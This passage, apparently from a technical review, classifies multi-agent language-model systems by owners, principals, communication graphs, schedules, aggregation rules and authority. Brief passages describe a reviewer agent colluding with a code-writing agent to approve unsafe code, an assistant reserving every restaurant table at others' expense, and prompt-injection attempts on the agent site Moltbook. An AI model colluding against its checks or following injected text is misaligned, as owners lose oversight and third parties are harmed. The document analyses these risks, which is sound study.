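The distinction between open and closed systems is older than language models. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes a system as open when parties with competing interests develop the agents and there is no access to an agent's internal state. Electronic marketplaces are one example. An agent in an open system may break the rules by mistake or on purpose, and the other parties cannot repair it. Open systems therefore need published rules, reputation and enforcement, which closed systems can mostly do without.

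An outside developer can learn from published rules what an agent's actions will count as. Artikis gives the example of a resource-sharing protocol in which agents ask a chair for exclusive use of the resource. Any agent can send any message at any time, so the rules distinguish what an agent can do from what it has the power or permission to do. If an agent asks again while its first request is pending, the chair ignores the new request but does not punish the agent. An agent that does something forbidden or fails to meet an obligation faces a sanction.

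Outside agents also have to find the rules. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) lists how they can do so as an open research question, along with how to monitor and enforce compliance when new agents and organizations appear while the system is running.

Agents that cannot inspect a stranger can judge it by its reputation, which is its record of past conduct. Reputation works only if an agent that has cheated cannot easily return under a new name. Enforcing rules also requires an agent to have a stable identity, and preferably a known owner, because software has no job or money of its own to lose. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes norms, which are shared standards of behavior, as a prominent alternative where no trusted authority can make and enforce decisions.

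### The single-principal assumption

Surveys of language-model agents mostly describe systems whose agents all act for one principal. The assumption is easiest to see in the formal definitions of Tran and colleagues. They write the output of a whole system as

y_collab = S(O_collab, E, x_collab | A, C)

Here O_collab is a collective set of goals, E is the shared environment, x_collab is the input, A is the set of agents and C is the set of channels between them. Each agent has its own objective, but the definition doesn't include who gave it that objective. The definition fits a company whose agents divide up a programming job. It fits a sale less well, because the output is a price that the buyer wants lower and the seller wants higher, and the only collective goal is a list of what each side wants.

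Tran and colleagues also assume that the agents have common ground, for example that they all use English and stay on topic. That assumption is reasonable when one developer writes all the prompts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, points out that it is riskier between organizations. Two companies' agents may both use a field named "deadline" or "authorised" but interpret it differently. Each agent then acts on its own interpretation, and neither side sees an error.

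The survey covers competition mainly as something a designer arranges. In one example, two agents play tic-tac-toe, and in another, two simulated restaurant managers compete for 50 customers. In each example, the same researchers set up both sides and could stop either. Tran and colleagues ask for mechanisms to keep competition beneficial to the "overall system goals", which makes sense only if someone is entitled to set those goals.

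Even work on connecting separately built agents can assume that the agents share a goal. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as agents that coordinate "to accomplish a common goal", though many of the protocols it classifies would work just as well for agents with opposing goals.

### Four cases

A reviewer can avoid the assumption by asking how many owners the agents have and what binds those owners to each other. An owner here is a party that supplies or runs agents. There are four main cases:

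- **One owner, one goal.** A company's agents divide up a task, as in ChatDev.
- **One owner, staged rivalry.** A designer sets agents against each other, as in a debate or a game.
- **Several owners, agreed terms.** Different parties' agents meet under rules that all the owners have accepted.
- **Several owners, no agreement.** Agents meet on the open internet, and no common rules bind their owners.

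Reid and colleagues instead use three tiers, and would put both single-owner cases under "singular governance", since one organization can change every agent. The rivalry is worth recording separately because it changes which failures are possible.

Participants can agree on terms among themselves or accept terms set by a platform's operator. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud by sharing patterns instead of customer data. On Amazon's marketplace, retailers' pricing software competes under rules that Amazon sets. Whether such an arrangement works as a market or a federation depends on its authority structure.

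Reid and colleagues count a business's service agent and its customers' agents as sharing rules only if the business can identify the customers and rely on them to keep to its terms. Otherwise they treat the encounter as open, even if the customers have accepted the terms. The same service agent can therefore share rules with some customers' agents and have open encounters with others.

This is another reason to classify each channel between agents separately instead of the whole system. Reid and colleagues define their tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents. If a company owns ten agents and one of them exchanges messages with a stranger's agent, no agreement governs that link, however well the company controls the rest. A department within a company can also count as an owner. Two departments with different budgets and interests may need agreed terms for their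 agents, just as two firms would.

### What a protocol makes possible

Agents from different owners can work together only if they can find each other and exchange messages that both can process, which is the purpose of agent-to-agent protocols. Sander and colleagues compared nine open-source protocols on five dimensions:

- counterparty, meaning whether the protocol connects an agent to other agents, to tools and data, or to both;
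- payload, meaning whether it carries conversation, structured data or both;
- interaction state, meaning whether it keeps track of a session across several messages;
- discovery mechanism, meaning how an agent finds the other party;
- schema flexibility, meaning whether the message format is fixed, chosen from a list or negotiated during the exchange.

Seven of the nine protocols can connect agents to other agents. All seven keep track of a session and can carry both text and structured data, so they could support a negotiation that lasts several turns.

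Discovery is the most useful dimension for telling the cases apart. Four protocols use static discovery, where an agent must already know the other's address. Four offer a central registry, and one, LMOS, combines several methods. Static discovery is enough for owners who sign a contract, since they can exchange addresses then, but strangers need a way to search. Google's Agent2Agent protocol supports both, because an owner can share an agent's description privately, post it at a standard address on its own website or publish it in a registry.

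Sander and colleagues describe the Agent Network Protocol as a peer-to-peer protocol for decentralized collaboration, but they classify its discovery mechanism as centralized. Even in a system described as decentralized, agents that communicate directly may depend on one registry to find each other, and whoever runs that registry may be able to keep an agent out.

Some protocols also reduce what agents must share in advance. With Agora, two agents can start in ordinary language, agree on a written description of a more efficient format, and then use that format. This helps them process each other's messages, but they can still interpret the same term differently.

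A protocol doesn't determine what goals the agents have, whether they tell the truth or who pays when something goes wrong. Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and policy enforcement were largely missing from the nine protocols. They chose their sample in July 2025, so newer protocols may do better. Google's Agent Payment Protocol, which they did not include, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). A signed mandate may help to show what a buyer's agent had permission to buy, but not whether the seller described the goods honestly. Liability for any loss still depends on contracts and law.

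### Which failures can arise

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures into three types according to the agents' goals and whether their cooperation is wanted:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together to achieve it.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different but partly compatible goals reach a bad outcome, meaning that at least one could have done better without making another worse off.
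- Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high together.

Applying these definitions to the four cases gives the following result:

| Case | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one goal | Yes | Only if the agents' actual goals diverge | Yes, for example between a worker and its checker |
| One owner, staged rivalry | Yes, in any part of the task they share | Yes, unless one side's gain is always the other's loss | Yes, if the rivals stop competing |
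| Several owners, agreed terms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several owners, no agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of owners therefore rules out very little. It has more effect on how likely a failure is and who can correct it.

Miscoordination is more likely when different parties train the agents. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one model on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without this training. Either convention works if everyone follows it, so a single owner could fix the problem by choosing one. Separate owners would have to notice the mismatch and then agree on a convention.

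Collusion in a closed system is easy to overlook because the owner wants most of the agents to cooperate. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it. If both in effect put finishing the code ahead of making it safe, the reviewer may approve faulty code, and the owner loses the protection the reviewer was supposed to provide. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposed safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating in this way.

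Agents with different owners can collude without anyone planning it. German gas stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite investigations that found a 28% increase in margins in duopoly markets. Those algorithms were not language models, but a language-model agent told to maximize profit could learn the same strategy.

Conflict can arise even if every agent serves its principal faithfully. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user benefits at the expense of other diners and the restaurants, but testing the assistant for obedience would not reveal a problem.

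Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents become better at communicating with each other and predicting each other's behavior. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue a selfish or unwanted goal more effectively.

### Two agent markets

A system can have several principals but only one operator. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week market in December 2025 in which Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each person had a budget of $100 and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run that counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

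Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. People did not seem to notice them, rating the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku result.

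Project Deal was a closed system by the usual definition, since Anthropic chose and ran every agent. But the agents bargained for people with opposing interests, so they did not share a single principal, as that definition assumes. A reviewer should record an agent's operator and its principal separately. In Project Deal, Anthropic, as the operator, could have stopped any agent, but the principals could not intervene even though they stood to lose from a bad deal.

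Bansal and colleagues studied larger markets in simulation, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. They scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, a complete order for $18 has a utility of $40 − $18 = $22. A $15 order from a restaurant without the requested parking has a fit of 0, so its utility is −$15.

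With ideal search results, some models came close to the best possible total utility. With more realistic search, returning 100 businesses instead of three reduced total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In a market with real owners, a business could exploit this by replying quickly with a poor offer.

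The models in both markets date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may be different for current models. Both markets were also more orderly than an open system would be, because one organization wrote the rules and ran all the agents.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is much closer to an open system. It is a discussion site for AI agents that opened on January 27, 2026 and works like Reddit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents up to October 6. The number of active agents peaked soon after launch at nearly 124,000 per week, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

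The number of agents in a system is a poor guide to the number of owners. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz that traced them to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. All the active agents in the dataset also used the same software framework, OpenClaw. A reviewer who treated each account as an independent party would greatly overestimate the system's diversity.

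Moltbook has weak versions of the three safeguards that open systems traditionally needed. It publishes guidance, but Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that agents ignored advice such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they execute. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the platform's reputation score, called karma. But linking an agent to a human operator is optional, so someone with dozens of accounts can probably abandon one with a bad score and lose little.

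Enforcement is difficult because the site does not check who or what is behind an account. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), researchers cannot determine whether a given agent is autonomous, directed by a person, or actually a person posting. A reviewer therefore could not identify the principal for many accounts.

The danger extends beyond the site, because many of these agents also work as personal assistants or programmers. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that an agent may follow as if its owner had written it. An agent that does so might misuse its access to the owner's files or accounts. Checking posts in advance would not have fully protected the agents, because according to another disclosure, anyone could edit existing posts without logging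 in.

### Why the assumption may still be reasonable

Moltbook is unusual, and most deployed systems are probably closed. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few organizations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. The main exception was programming tools in which an orchestrator starts its own workers. Customer-service systems sometimes pass a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time and receives the full context. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues also described multi-agent systems as rare and often highly controlled.

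It is reasonable to assume that these systems have a single principal. The company sets the goal, writes the prompts and can shut down every agent, so a reviewer would gain little from a detailed record of reputation and sanctions. A survey of such systems can reasonably describe them through collective goals, but it would be a mistake to apply its conclusions to agents that bargain for different people.

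Closed systems can also become open without any change to their design. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to use customer-facing services built for people. Within companies, assistants that serve different employees may affect each other through shared calendars, documents or code. An owner who lists only the agents they have deployed will miss these connections.

A reviewer can find where outside agents could influence a system by checking who can write to each source its agents read. For example, an insurer's claims system may contain only the insurer's own agents but still read a claim form that a customer's agent filled in.

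## Drawing who sends messages to whom

Once a reviewer knows whose agents a system contains, they next draw its communication graph, which many papers call the topology. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from A1 to A2 means A2 receives A1's output. Labels such as "centralized" are supposed to summarize this graph, so drawing it before choosing a label is safer.

### Drawing the graph

The code that assembles each agent's prompt is the best evidence of who sends messages to whom. For each agent, the reviewer notes whose outputs the program inserts into the prompt and draws an arrow from each source to that agent. The reviewer draws a shared file or message board as its own point, with arrows from the agents that write to it and to the agents that read it.

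The reviewer also has to decide whether to draw all the links the program allows or only those the agents used. *COOP²* (2026) defines a link as the ability to send a message, whereas a log shows only the messages sent. For a safety review, it is better to draw every permitted link and mark the ones used, because an agent that never contacted another agent in ten test runs may still do so in the eleventh.

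Most drawings resemble one of six shapes:

- **Star:** a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no links to each other.
- **Chain:** each agent passes its output to the next one. A link from the last agent back to the first turns the chain into a cycle.
- **Tree:** links branch out from one root agent, and every other agent has exactly one parent.
- **Layered network:** agents work in stages, and each stage receives the outputs of the stage before it.
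- **Full mesh:** every agent receives messages from every other agent. Papers also call this a complete or fully connected graph.
- **Shared message pool:** agents post messages to a common store and read from it.

These shapes overlap. A star is a tree with one level of branches, and a chain is a layered network with one agent per layer. Two agents that send each other messages form both a star and a full mesh, so shape is informative only for larger groups.

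### From the graph to the survey label

The table shows the closest label for each shape in three of the surveys, based on their definitions and examples.

| Shape | Guo and colleagues | Tran and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Centralized | Centralized | Usually hierarchical |
| Chain | Layered | Hierarchical, if authority differs by level | Hierarchical |
| Tree | Layered | Hierarchical | Hierarchical |
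| Layered network | Layered | Hierarchical | Hierarchical |
| Full mesh | Decentralized | Decentralized | Flat |
| Shared message pool | Shared message pool | No separate label | No separate label |

Guo and colleagues define their labels mostly by how agents are connected. In a centralized system, one or more central agents coordinate communication, and the others interact mainly through them. In a layered system, agents at each level have distinct roles and interact mainly within their own level or with adjacent ones. In a decentralized system, agents communicate directly with each other, peer-to-peer.

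Tran and colleagues use two definitions of "centralized". Their text describes a star, in which every agent connects to a central one, but their summary table describes a system in which a central agent makes the decisions. The definitions conflict when the agents in a star vote on the answer, because that system is centralized under the first definition but not the second.

Yan and colleagues have no "centralized" label. Their flat architecture has no ranks or central oversight, which excludes most stars, and in their hierarchical architecture, higher-level agents guide lower-level ones. They also classify Chain-of-Agents as hierarchical, although its agents just take turns summarizing earlier contributions and adding their own. The label "hierarchical" in their tables is therefore weak evidence that one agent supervises another.

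Some graphs fall between two labels. *Topology Matters* (2025) includes a "star-ring", a star whose outer agents also form a ring. With five agents and two-way links, the star has 8 arrows and the ring adds another 8, for a total of 16, compared with 20 in a full mesh. A reviewer could call this system centralized because it has a hub, but two of each outer agent's three links go to other outer agents. Reporting the number of links between outer agents is more useful than arguing about the label.

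### Adding the schedule and the aggregation rule

A graph specifies where messages can go but not when agents speak or how the system reaches its final answer. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, represent a system with three elements:

M = (G, S, f)

G is the communication graph. The schedule S lists the agents the program calls in each round. The aggregation rule f turns the agents' outputs into one final output, for example by majority vote or by taking a particular agent's answer.

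One example is a hiring system with a résumé screener (A1), a human-resources assistant (A2) and a hiring manager (A3). The graph has four arrows: A1→A2, A1→A3, A2→A3 and A3→A2. The schedule is A1, A2, A3, A2, A3, so the assistant and the manager each speak twice. The aggregation rule selects the manager's last answer. If the program stopped after three rounds, the graph would be the same, but the assistant could not respond to the manager's opinion.

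The same notation makes it easy to compare larger systems. Chataigner and colleagues use five agents in each of their networks, with these schedules for the star, chain and full mesh:

- In the star, the central agent A1 answers first, the four outer agents respond to it, and A1 then makes the final decision.
- In the chain, A1 to A5 answer in order. Each sees only the answer immediately before its own, and A5 decides.
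- In the full mesh, all five agents answer at once in each of three rounds. From the second round on, each sees the other four agents' previous answers. The final answers go to a majority vote.

Counting one message each time an agent receives another agent's answer gives:

| | Star | Chain | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed links | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Answers written | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Messages after each round | 4, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 20, 20, 0 |
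| Total messages | 8 | 4 | 40 |
| Later answers between A1's first answer and the output | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The last round produces no messages between agents because its answers go straight to the output or the vote. The bottom row counts how many times agents rework the information in A1's first answer before the system produces its output. The count is four in the chain, where A2, A3, A4 and A5 each rework it. It is two in the star, where an outer agent responds and then A1 decides, and two in the mesh, where the information is reworked once in the second round and once in the third. An outer agent's answer in the star is reworked only once, in A1's final decision.

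For n agents, the star has 2(n − 1) directed links, the chain has n − 1 and the full mesh has n(n − 1). With 100 agents, that is 198, 99 and 9,900 links.

Chataigner and colleagues also use a partial mesh, in which each of the five agents receives answers from three others, making 15 directed links. Because 15 is odd, the links cannot all be two-way. At least one agent therefore receives answers from an agent to which it sends none, and a drawing without arrowheads would not show this.

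### Same graph, different system

The schedule alone can greatly affect what information the agents have when they answer. Suppose the program keeps all 20 links of the full mesh but calls each agent once, in order. A1 answers without seeing any other agent's answer, A2 sees one answer, and A5 sees four. The agents receive only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 messages before they answer, so half of the links don't affect the result.

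Papers use different names for this arrangement. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) and *COOP²* call it a chain, because the agents speak in order. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) calls the same ten links a complete graph, because every pair of agents has a link in one direction. Chataigner and colleagues' chain has only four links. Readers comparing results for "chains" therefore need to check whether each agent reads every earlier answer or only the latest one.

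The schedule also matters in a star. If the central agent speaks first, it can influence all the outer agents. If the outer agents speak first, as in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, they answer independently, and the central agent then reads their answers. A log of this system would show only four of the star's eight links in use.

Systems with the same label in a survey can differ in when their agents speak. Yan and colleagues classify seven systems as flat, but in their separate table of speaking orders, agents speak one at a time in three of them and simultaneously in another three. In the seventh, agents speak simultaneously and another agent summarizes what they said. Yan and colleagues say that speaking in turn is slower and lets early mistakes carry forward, while agents that speak simultaneously may rely on outdated information.

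The aggregation rule can reverse the result even if the messages stay the same. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 finish with "true" while A4 and A5 finish with "false". A majority vote gives "true", but a rule that takes A5's answer gives "false". A rule that requires more than two-thirds agreement gives no answer yet, since three out of five is 60%.

This also makes some comparisons between graphs hard to interpret. In their study of how biased answers spread, Chataigner and colleagues choose the final answer by vote in the two meshes but leave it to a designated agent in the star, chain and cycle. A difference between a mesh and the chain could therefore come from the graph, the schedule or the aggregation rule. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses the same voting rule for every network, which rules out the aggregation rule as an explanation. But the central agent in its star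 has only one vote, so the outer agents can outvote it, even though readers may expect the hub of a star to make the final decision.

Even together, G, S and f don't specify how much each agent remembers. Chataigner and colleagues' procedure for running a system has a separate rule for choosing which earlier messages an agent sees. In the third round of the full mesh, an agent that keeps the whole discussion can return to a first-round argument, while an agent that sees only the latest answers cannot. A reviewer should record this rule next to the schedule.

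### What a shared message pool can hide

A drawing of a shared message pool with five agents usually has five arrows into the pool and five out of it. Each agent receives only the messages it subscribes to, but the arrows don't show which ones, so all pools look alike.

To find the actual graph, the reviewer can remove the pool and draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the second subscribes to something the first publishes. If each agent's messages have their own category, the same pool can produce any of the other shapes:

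- If every agent subscribes to everything, the result is a full mesh with 20 links.
- If A2 subscribes only to A1's messages, A3 only to A2's and so on, the result is a chain with 4 links.
- If A1 subscribes to everyone and the others subscribe only to A1, the result is a star with 8 links.

The designer can implement any graph by subscribing each agent to exactly the agents whose arrows point to it. This works only if an agent can subscribe to one sender's messages without also receiving another's. If agents subscribe by category and A3 and A4 both publish "test reports", an agent gets reports from both or neither.

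This helps explain why one system can have two defensible labels. Guo and colleagues based their "shared message pool" category on MetaGPT, the simulated software company whose agents exchange documents. *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies MetaGPT as a chain. The first label describes where the documents are stored, and the second the order of work, from requirements to design to code. MetaGPT's subscriptions also affect its schedule, because an agent starts only when the documents it needs have arrived.

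A subscription may only filter messages for convenience, without limiting what an agent can read. If agents can change their subscriptions or search the whole pool, the permitted graph is a full mesh even if messages usually follow a chain. Messages may also stay in the pool, so an agent could read messages written long before it joined. A reviewer should therefore check who can read the pool and how long messages remain there.

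### When only a log is available

Outside reviewers often cannot see the code, so they have to infer the graph from the log of a run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAScope, a tool that does this automatically. It replaces the agents' names with placeholders and asks a language model to identify relations such as control, feedback and reading from a pool. The model must cite a passage in the log for each relation. After checking these citations, the tool assigns one of Guo and colleagues' four labels or abstains.

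The tool correctly labeled 798 of 851 logs from existing systems, or 93.8%. Its accuracy is probably lower on unfamiliar systems. The researchers included only logs for which several sources, including votes by language models, agreed on the label. All the logs with a given label also came from a single system, so clues about the system could help identify the label.

A harder test used the same software to build all four structures, and accuracy fell to 76.5% across 408 logs. Shared pools were the most difficult to identify, at 56.9%, perhaps because a log may not show which agent read which message. Among the existing systems, most errors involved ChatDev, which builds software in a fixed sequence of phases. The tool sometimes labeled it centralized instead of layered when the first agent coordinated the others more than the design suggested.

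When a system fits more than one label, MAScope gives priority to evidence of a shared message pool, then to independent or mutual activity, then to persistent delegation, then to a one-way flow of information. A system with both an orchestrator and a shared pool can therefore be labelled "shared message pool", which doesn't show that it has an orchestrator. A different order of priority would give the same log a different label.

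### Why "team", "society" and "hybrid" are not shapes

Yan and colleagues define a team architecture as one that divides agents into specialized groups. This definition describes how the system divides the work but doesn't specify which agents exchange messages. Suppose that A1, A2 and A3 write software while A4 and A5 test it. If all the agents within each group exchange messages with each other, the first group has 6 directed links and the second has 2. A two-way link between A3 and A4 brings the total to 10. The designer could instead keep the same two teams but make A1 the hub of a star that includes all five agents, which has 8 directed links.

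*HyperAgent* (2025) points out that an ordinary graph represents only relationships between pairs and cannot show that several agents form a unit working on a shared task. A hypergraph can, because a single link may join three or more agents. But a link joining A1, A2 and A3 would show only that they work together, so a reviewer would still need the arrows to know who receives whose messages.

In the same survey, "society" means a large social setting with shared norms or rules, where group behavior emerges from many interactions. In Smallville, one of the survey's examples, agents talk when they meet, so the links in use change as they move. Agents in another society might communicate only through a central market, which would give it a very different graph under the same label.

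A "hybrid" system combines several architectures. The term is useful for showing that one label is not enough, but it doesn't specify which parts have which structure. Labeling each part separately is better, for example "a star of five agents, one of which leads a chain of three".

### Graphs that change during a run

DyLAN is the best-known early example of a system whose links change as it runs. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a network with one layer per time step. The lead author of the MAScope paper is a different Liu.

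Before the main task, DyLAN scores candidate agents in a trial run and selects the most useful ones. The selected agents then answer in steps, each reading the answers from the previous step. Partway through, another language model ranks the answers, and only the highest-ranked agents continue. If A_t is the set of agents active at step t, the links to the next step are

E(t, t+1) = A_t × A_{t+1}

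The multiplication sign means that every agent active at one step has a link to every agent active at the next. If five agents answer twice and the ranker then keeps three, there are 5 × 5 = 25 links between the first two steps and 5 × 3 = 15 between the second and third. Five of the first 25 links carry an agent's own earlier answer forward. The run ends when it reaches a maximum number of steps or when more than two-thirds of the agents in a step give consistent answers, which requires four agents in a step of five and all three in a step of three.

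Guo and colleagues label DyLAN "layered", and Tran and colleagues put it under "hierarchical", but its layers are successive time steps rather than ranks. The agents that remain active all read each other's answers, so at any one step they resemble a full mesh. Drawing a new layer for every round would make an ordinary debate look layered too. A reviewer should therefore check whether a diagram's layers contain different agents or the same agents at different times. DyLAN's ranker needs a separate entry because it can exclude the other agents.

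More recent systems can change the links without removing any agents. In *DyTopo* (2026), agents describe in each round what information they need and what they can offer. The program compares these descriptions by meaning and opens a link only where an offer matches a need. The graph therefore depends on the task and on what the agents write, and a log of one run records only one of many possible graphs.

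*TodyComm* (2026) represents a run as a sequence of graphs, one for each round, followed by a graph for the final decision. This format also works well for classification. A reviewer can label each graph and record what causes the links to change. If an orchestrator only starts more workers, the graph grows but remains a star, so one label is enough. If a star becomes a full mesh after the first round, the record should list both labels in order.

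A single drawing of every link that could ever open is also useful, because it shows the greatest possible exposure. But it can contain paths that no message could follow. Suppose A2 can write to A3 only in round 1, and A1 can write to A2 only in round 2. The drawing shows a path from A1 to A3 through A2, but A1's message arrives too late for A2 to pass it on. If the link from A2 to A3 could also open in round 3, A1's message could reach A3.

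## Drawing who has authority over whom

A communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others, but not whose instructions an agent must follow. The message "use the older database" could be a peer agent's suggestion or an orchestrator's order, and the graph would show the same arrow for both. A reviewer therefore needs a second graph to show authority, in which an arrow from A1 to A2 means that A1 can instruct, overrule or stop A2. This second graph should include people as well as agents.

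Researchers distinguished the flow of data from the flow of control long before multi-agent systems used language models. In *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, Horling and Lesser (2005) define an organization as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behavior. In a typical hierarchy, they write, data travels up the tree while control travels down it.

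### Ten older forms of organization

Horling and Lesser describe nine basic forms and a tenth, the compound, which combines them. The table shows who decides in each form, how long it lasts and what holds it together.

| Form | Who decides | How long it lasts | What binds the members | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Agents higher in a tree direct those below | No typical length | Subordination, usually based on dividing up a goal | Copes well with large numbers | Brittle; prone to bottlenecks and delays |
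| Holarchy | Each unit decides how to do what a larger unit asks | No typical length | Membership of units nested in larger units | Makes use of the units' independence | Performance is hard to predict |
| Coalition | Usually no ranks; a leading agent may represent the group | Until it has served its purpose or too many leave | Expected gain from joining forces | Strength in numbers | Forming it may cost more than it gains |
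| Team | Members coordinate and take on roles | As long as the shared goal | Commitment to a common goal | Can handle larger problems | More communication |
| Congregation | Each agent for itself | Long, though members come and go | Similar or complementary abilities and needs | Partners are easier to find | May leave out the best partner |
| Society | Each agent, within common rules | Can outlast all its members | Norms or laws, sometimes with penalties | Public services and clear conventions | Agents need extra abilities to take part |
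| Federation | A delegate acts for the group | Through a stream of different tasks | Members give up some independence to the delegate | Matching, brokering and translation | The delegate can become a bottleneck |
| Market | Traders choose their bids; a seller or auctioneer picks the winner | Often exists before the traders arrive | Prices and the market's rules | Good at allocating goods and tasks | Collusion; difficult calculations |
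| Matrix | Several managers direct the same agent | No typical length | Several lines of authority | Managers can share a scarce agent | Managers may give conflicting orders |
| Compound | Differs by function | Depends on the parts | A mixture | Combines the benefits of several forms | Combines their drawbacks and needs more capable agents |

Hierarchies with the same tree as their communication graph can distribute authority very differently. In what Horling and Lesser call a simple hierarchy, one agent at the top makes the decisions. In a uniform hierarchy, agents throughout the tree have authority and pass a decision upward only when necessary. In a multi-divisional hierarchy, each division fully controls its own product, and an agent above the divisions may evaluate them and offer guidance but takes no part in their decisions. If an agent at the bottom starts deleting the wrong files,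 the top agent of a simple hierarchy can order it to stop, while an agent above the divisions can only advise.

In a market, traders accept the auctioneer's decision about who wins but do not give up "operational authority". The auctioneer can therefore turn down a bid for a job but cannot tell the winner how to do the work.

The older names are also somewhat imprecise. Horling and Lesser acknowledge that hierarchies resemble holarchies and coalitions resemble congregations, and that they focused on extreme examples to keep the classes distinct. A reviewer will probably find the three questions in the table's middle columns more useful than the ten names.

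### What language-model surveys kept and lost

Yan and colleagues sort systems by architecture into flat, hierarchical, team, society and hybrid. Zhao and colleagues sort them into centralized, decentralized and hierarchical architectures. Neither survey has a category for holarchies, coalitions, congregations, federations, markets or matrix organizations.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) warns that the rapid growth of language-model agents may lead researchers to abandon principles that took decades to establish. Some of the losses are harmless. A congregation, for example, mainly saves agents from searching a large population for partners, which is rarely a problem when a developer has chosen and connected five agents. A more worrying change is that some of the names still in use now mean something else.

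The term "team" no longer always means that agents share a goal. For Horling and Lesser, team members try to maximize the success of the team's goal, not their own. In STEAM, an older architecture, agents announce a joint task and wait until all the participants have committed to it. An agent that later finds the task finished, impossible or irrelevant must tell the others before acting on that knowledge. For Yan and colleagues, a team need only be a specialized group, and one of their teams, the political simulation POLCA, has "mixed" goals. The label "team" in their tables therefore doesn't imply that the agents will warn each other when a plan fails.

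The term "society" used to mean an open system, with rules that newcomers can read before joining. An agent may negotiate its entry with a representative of the society, and institutions may check that members keep their contracts. Yan and colleagues keep the idea of shared norms, but their main examples are simulations such as Smallville, in which one group of researchers created every agent and could switch off any that misbehaved.

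The term "hierarchical" no longer distinguishes the ways authority can be spread through a tree. Zhao and colleagues describe instructions passing down and results passing up, but they don't say whether an agent in the middle can refuse an instruction or decide something on its own. They also treat "centralized" as a separate category, while Horling and Lesser count one manager with directly controlled workers as the simplest hierarchy. *MALBO* (2025) describes a single research system, with a lead agent and parallel sub-agents, as both centralized and hierarchical. This fits Horling and Lesser's older definition but puts the system in two of Zhao and colleagues' three categories.

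Some definitions combine messages and authority. *Exploring Large Language Model based Intelligent Agents* (2024) uses a graph in which an edge between two agents represents both "message passing and relationship". The survey also lists "hierarchical" alongside cooperative, competitive and mixed, although those three terms describe the agents' aims, and two agents can cooperate whether or not one of them is in charge.

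The "hybrid" architecture most closely resembles the compound organization, and Yan and colleagues introduce it in almost the same words that Horling and Lesser used in their older survey. But Horling and Lesser add that a system may have one organization for control, another for data flow and a third for discovery. Yan and colleagues instead describe hybrids as combinations of communication structures, which leaves out the point that control and data can follow different paths.

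Losing the matrix organization also creates a practical problem, because an agent that takes instructions from both an orchestrator and a user has two managers. Horling and Lesser describe a network of sensors in which three or more managers could compete for one sensor. The designers ranked the tasks, so that tracking a known target came before scanning for new ones. The sensor could also divide its time between managers, and managers of competing tracking tasks could negotiate directly. Without such a rule, a reviewer cannot predict whose instruction an agent will follow.

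### What the hub of a star can do

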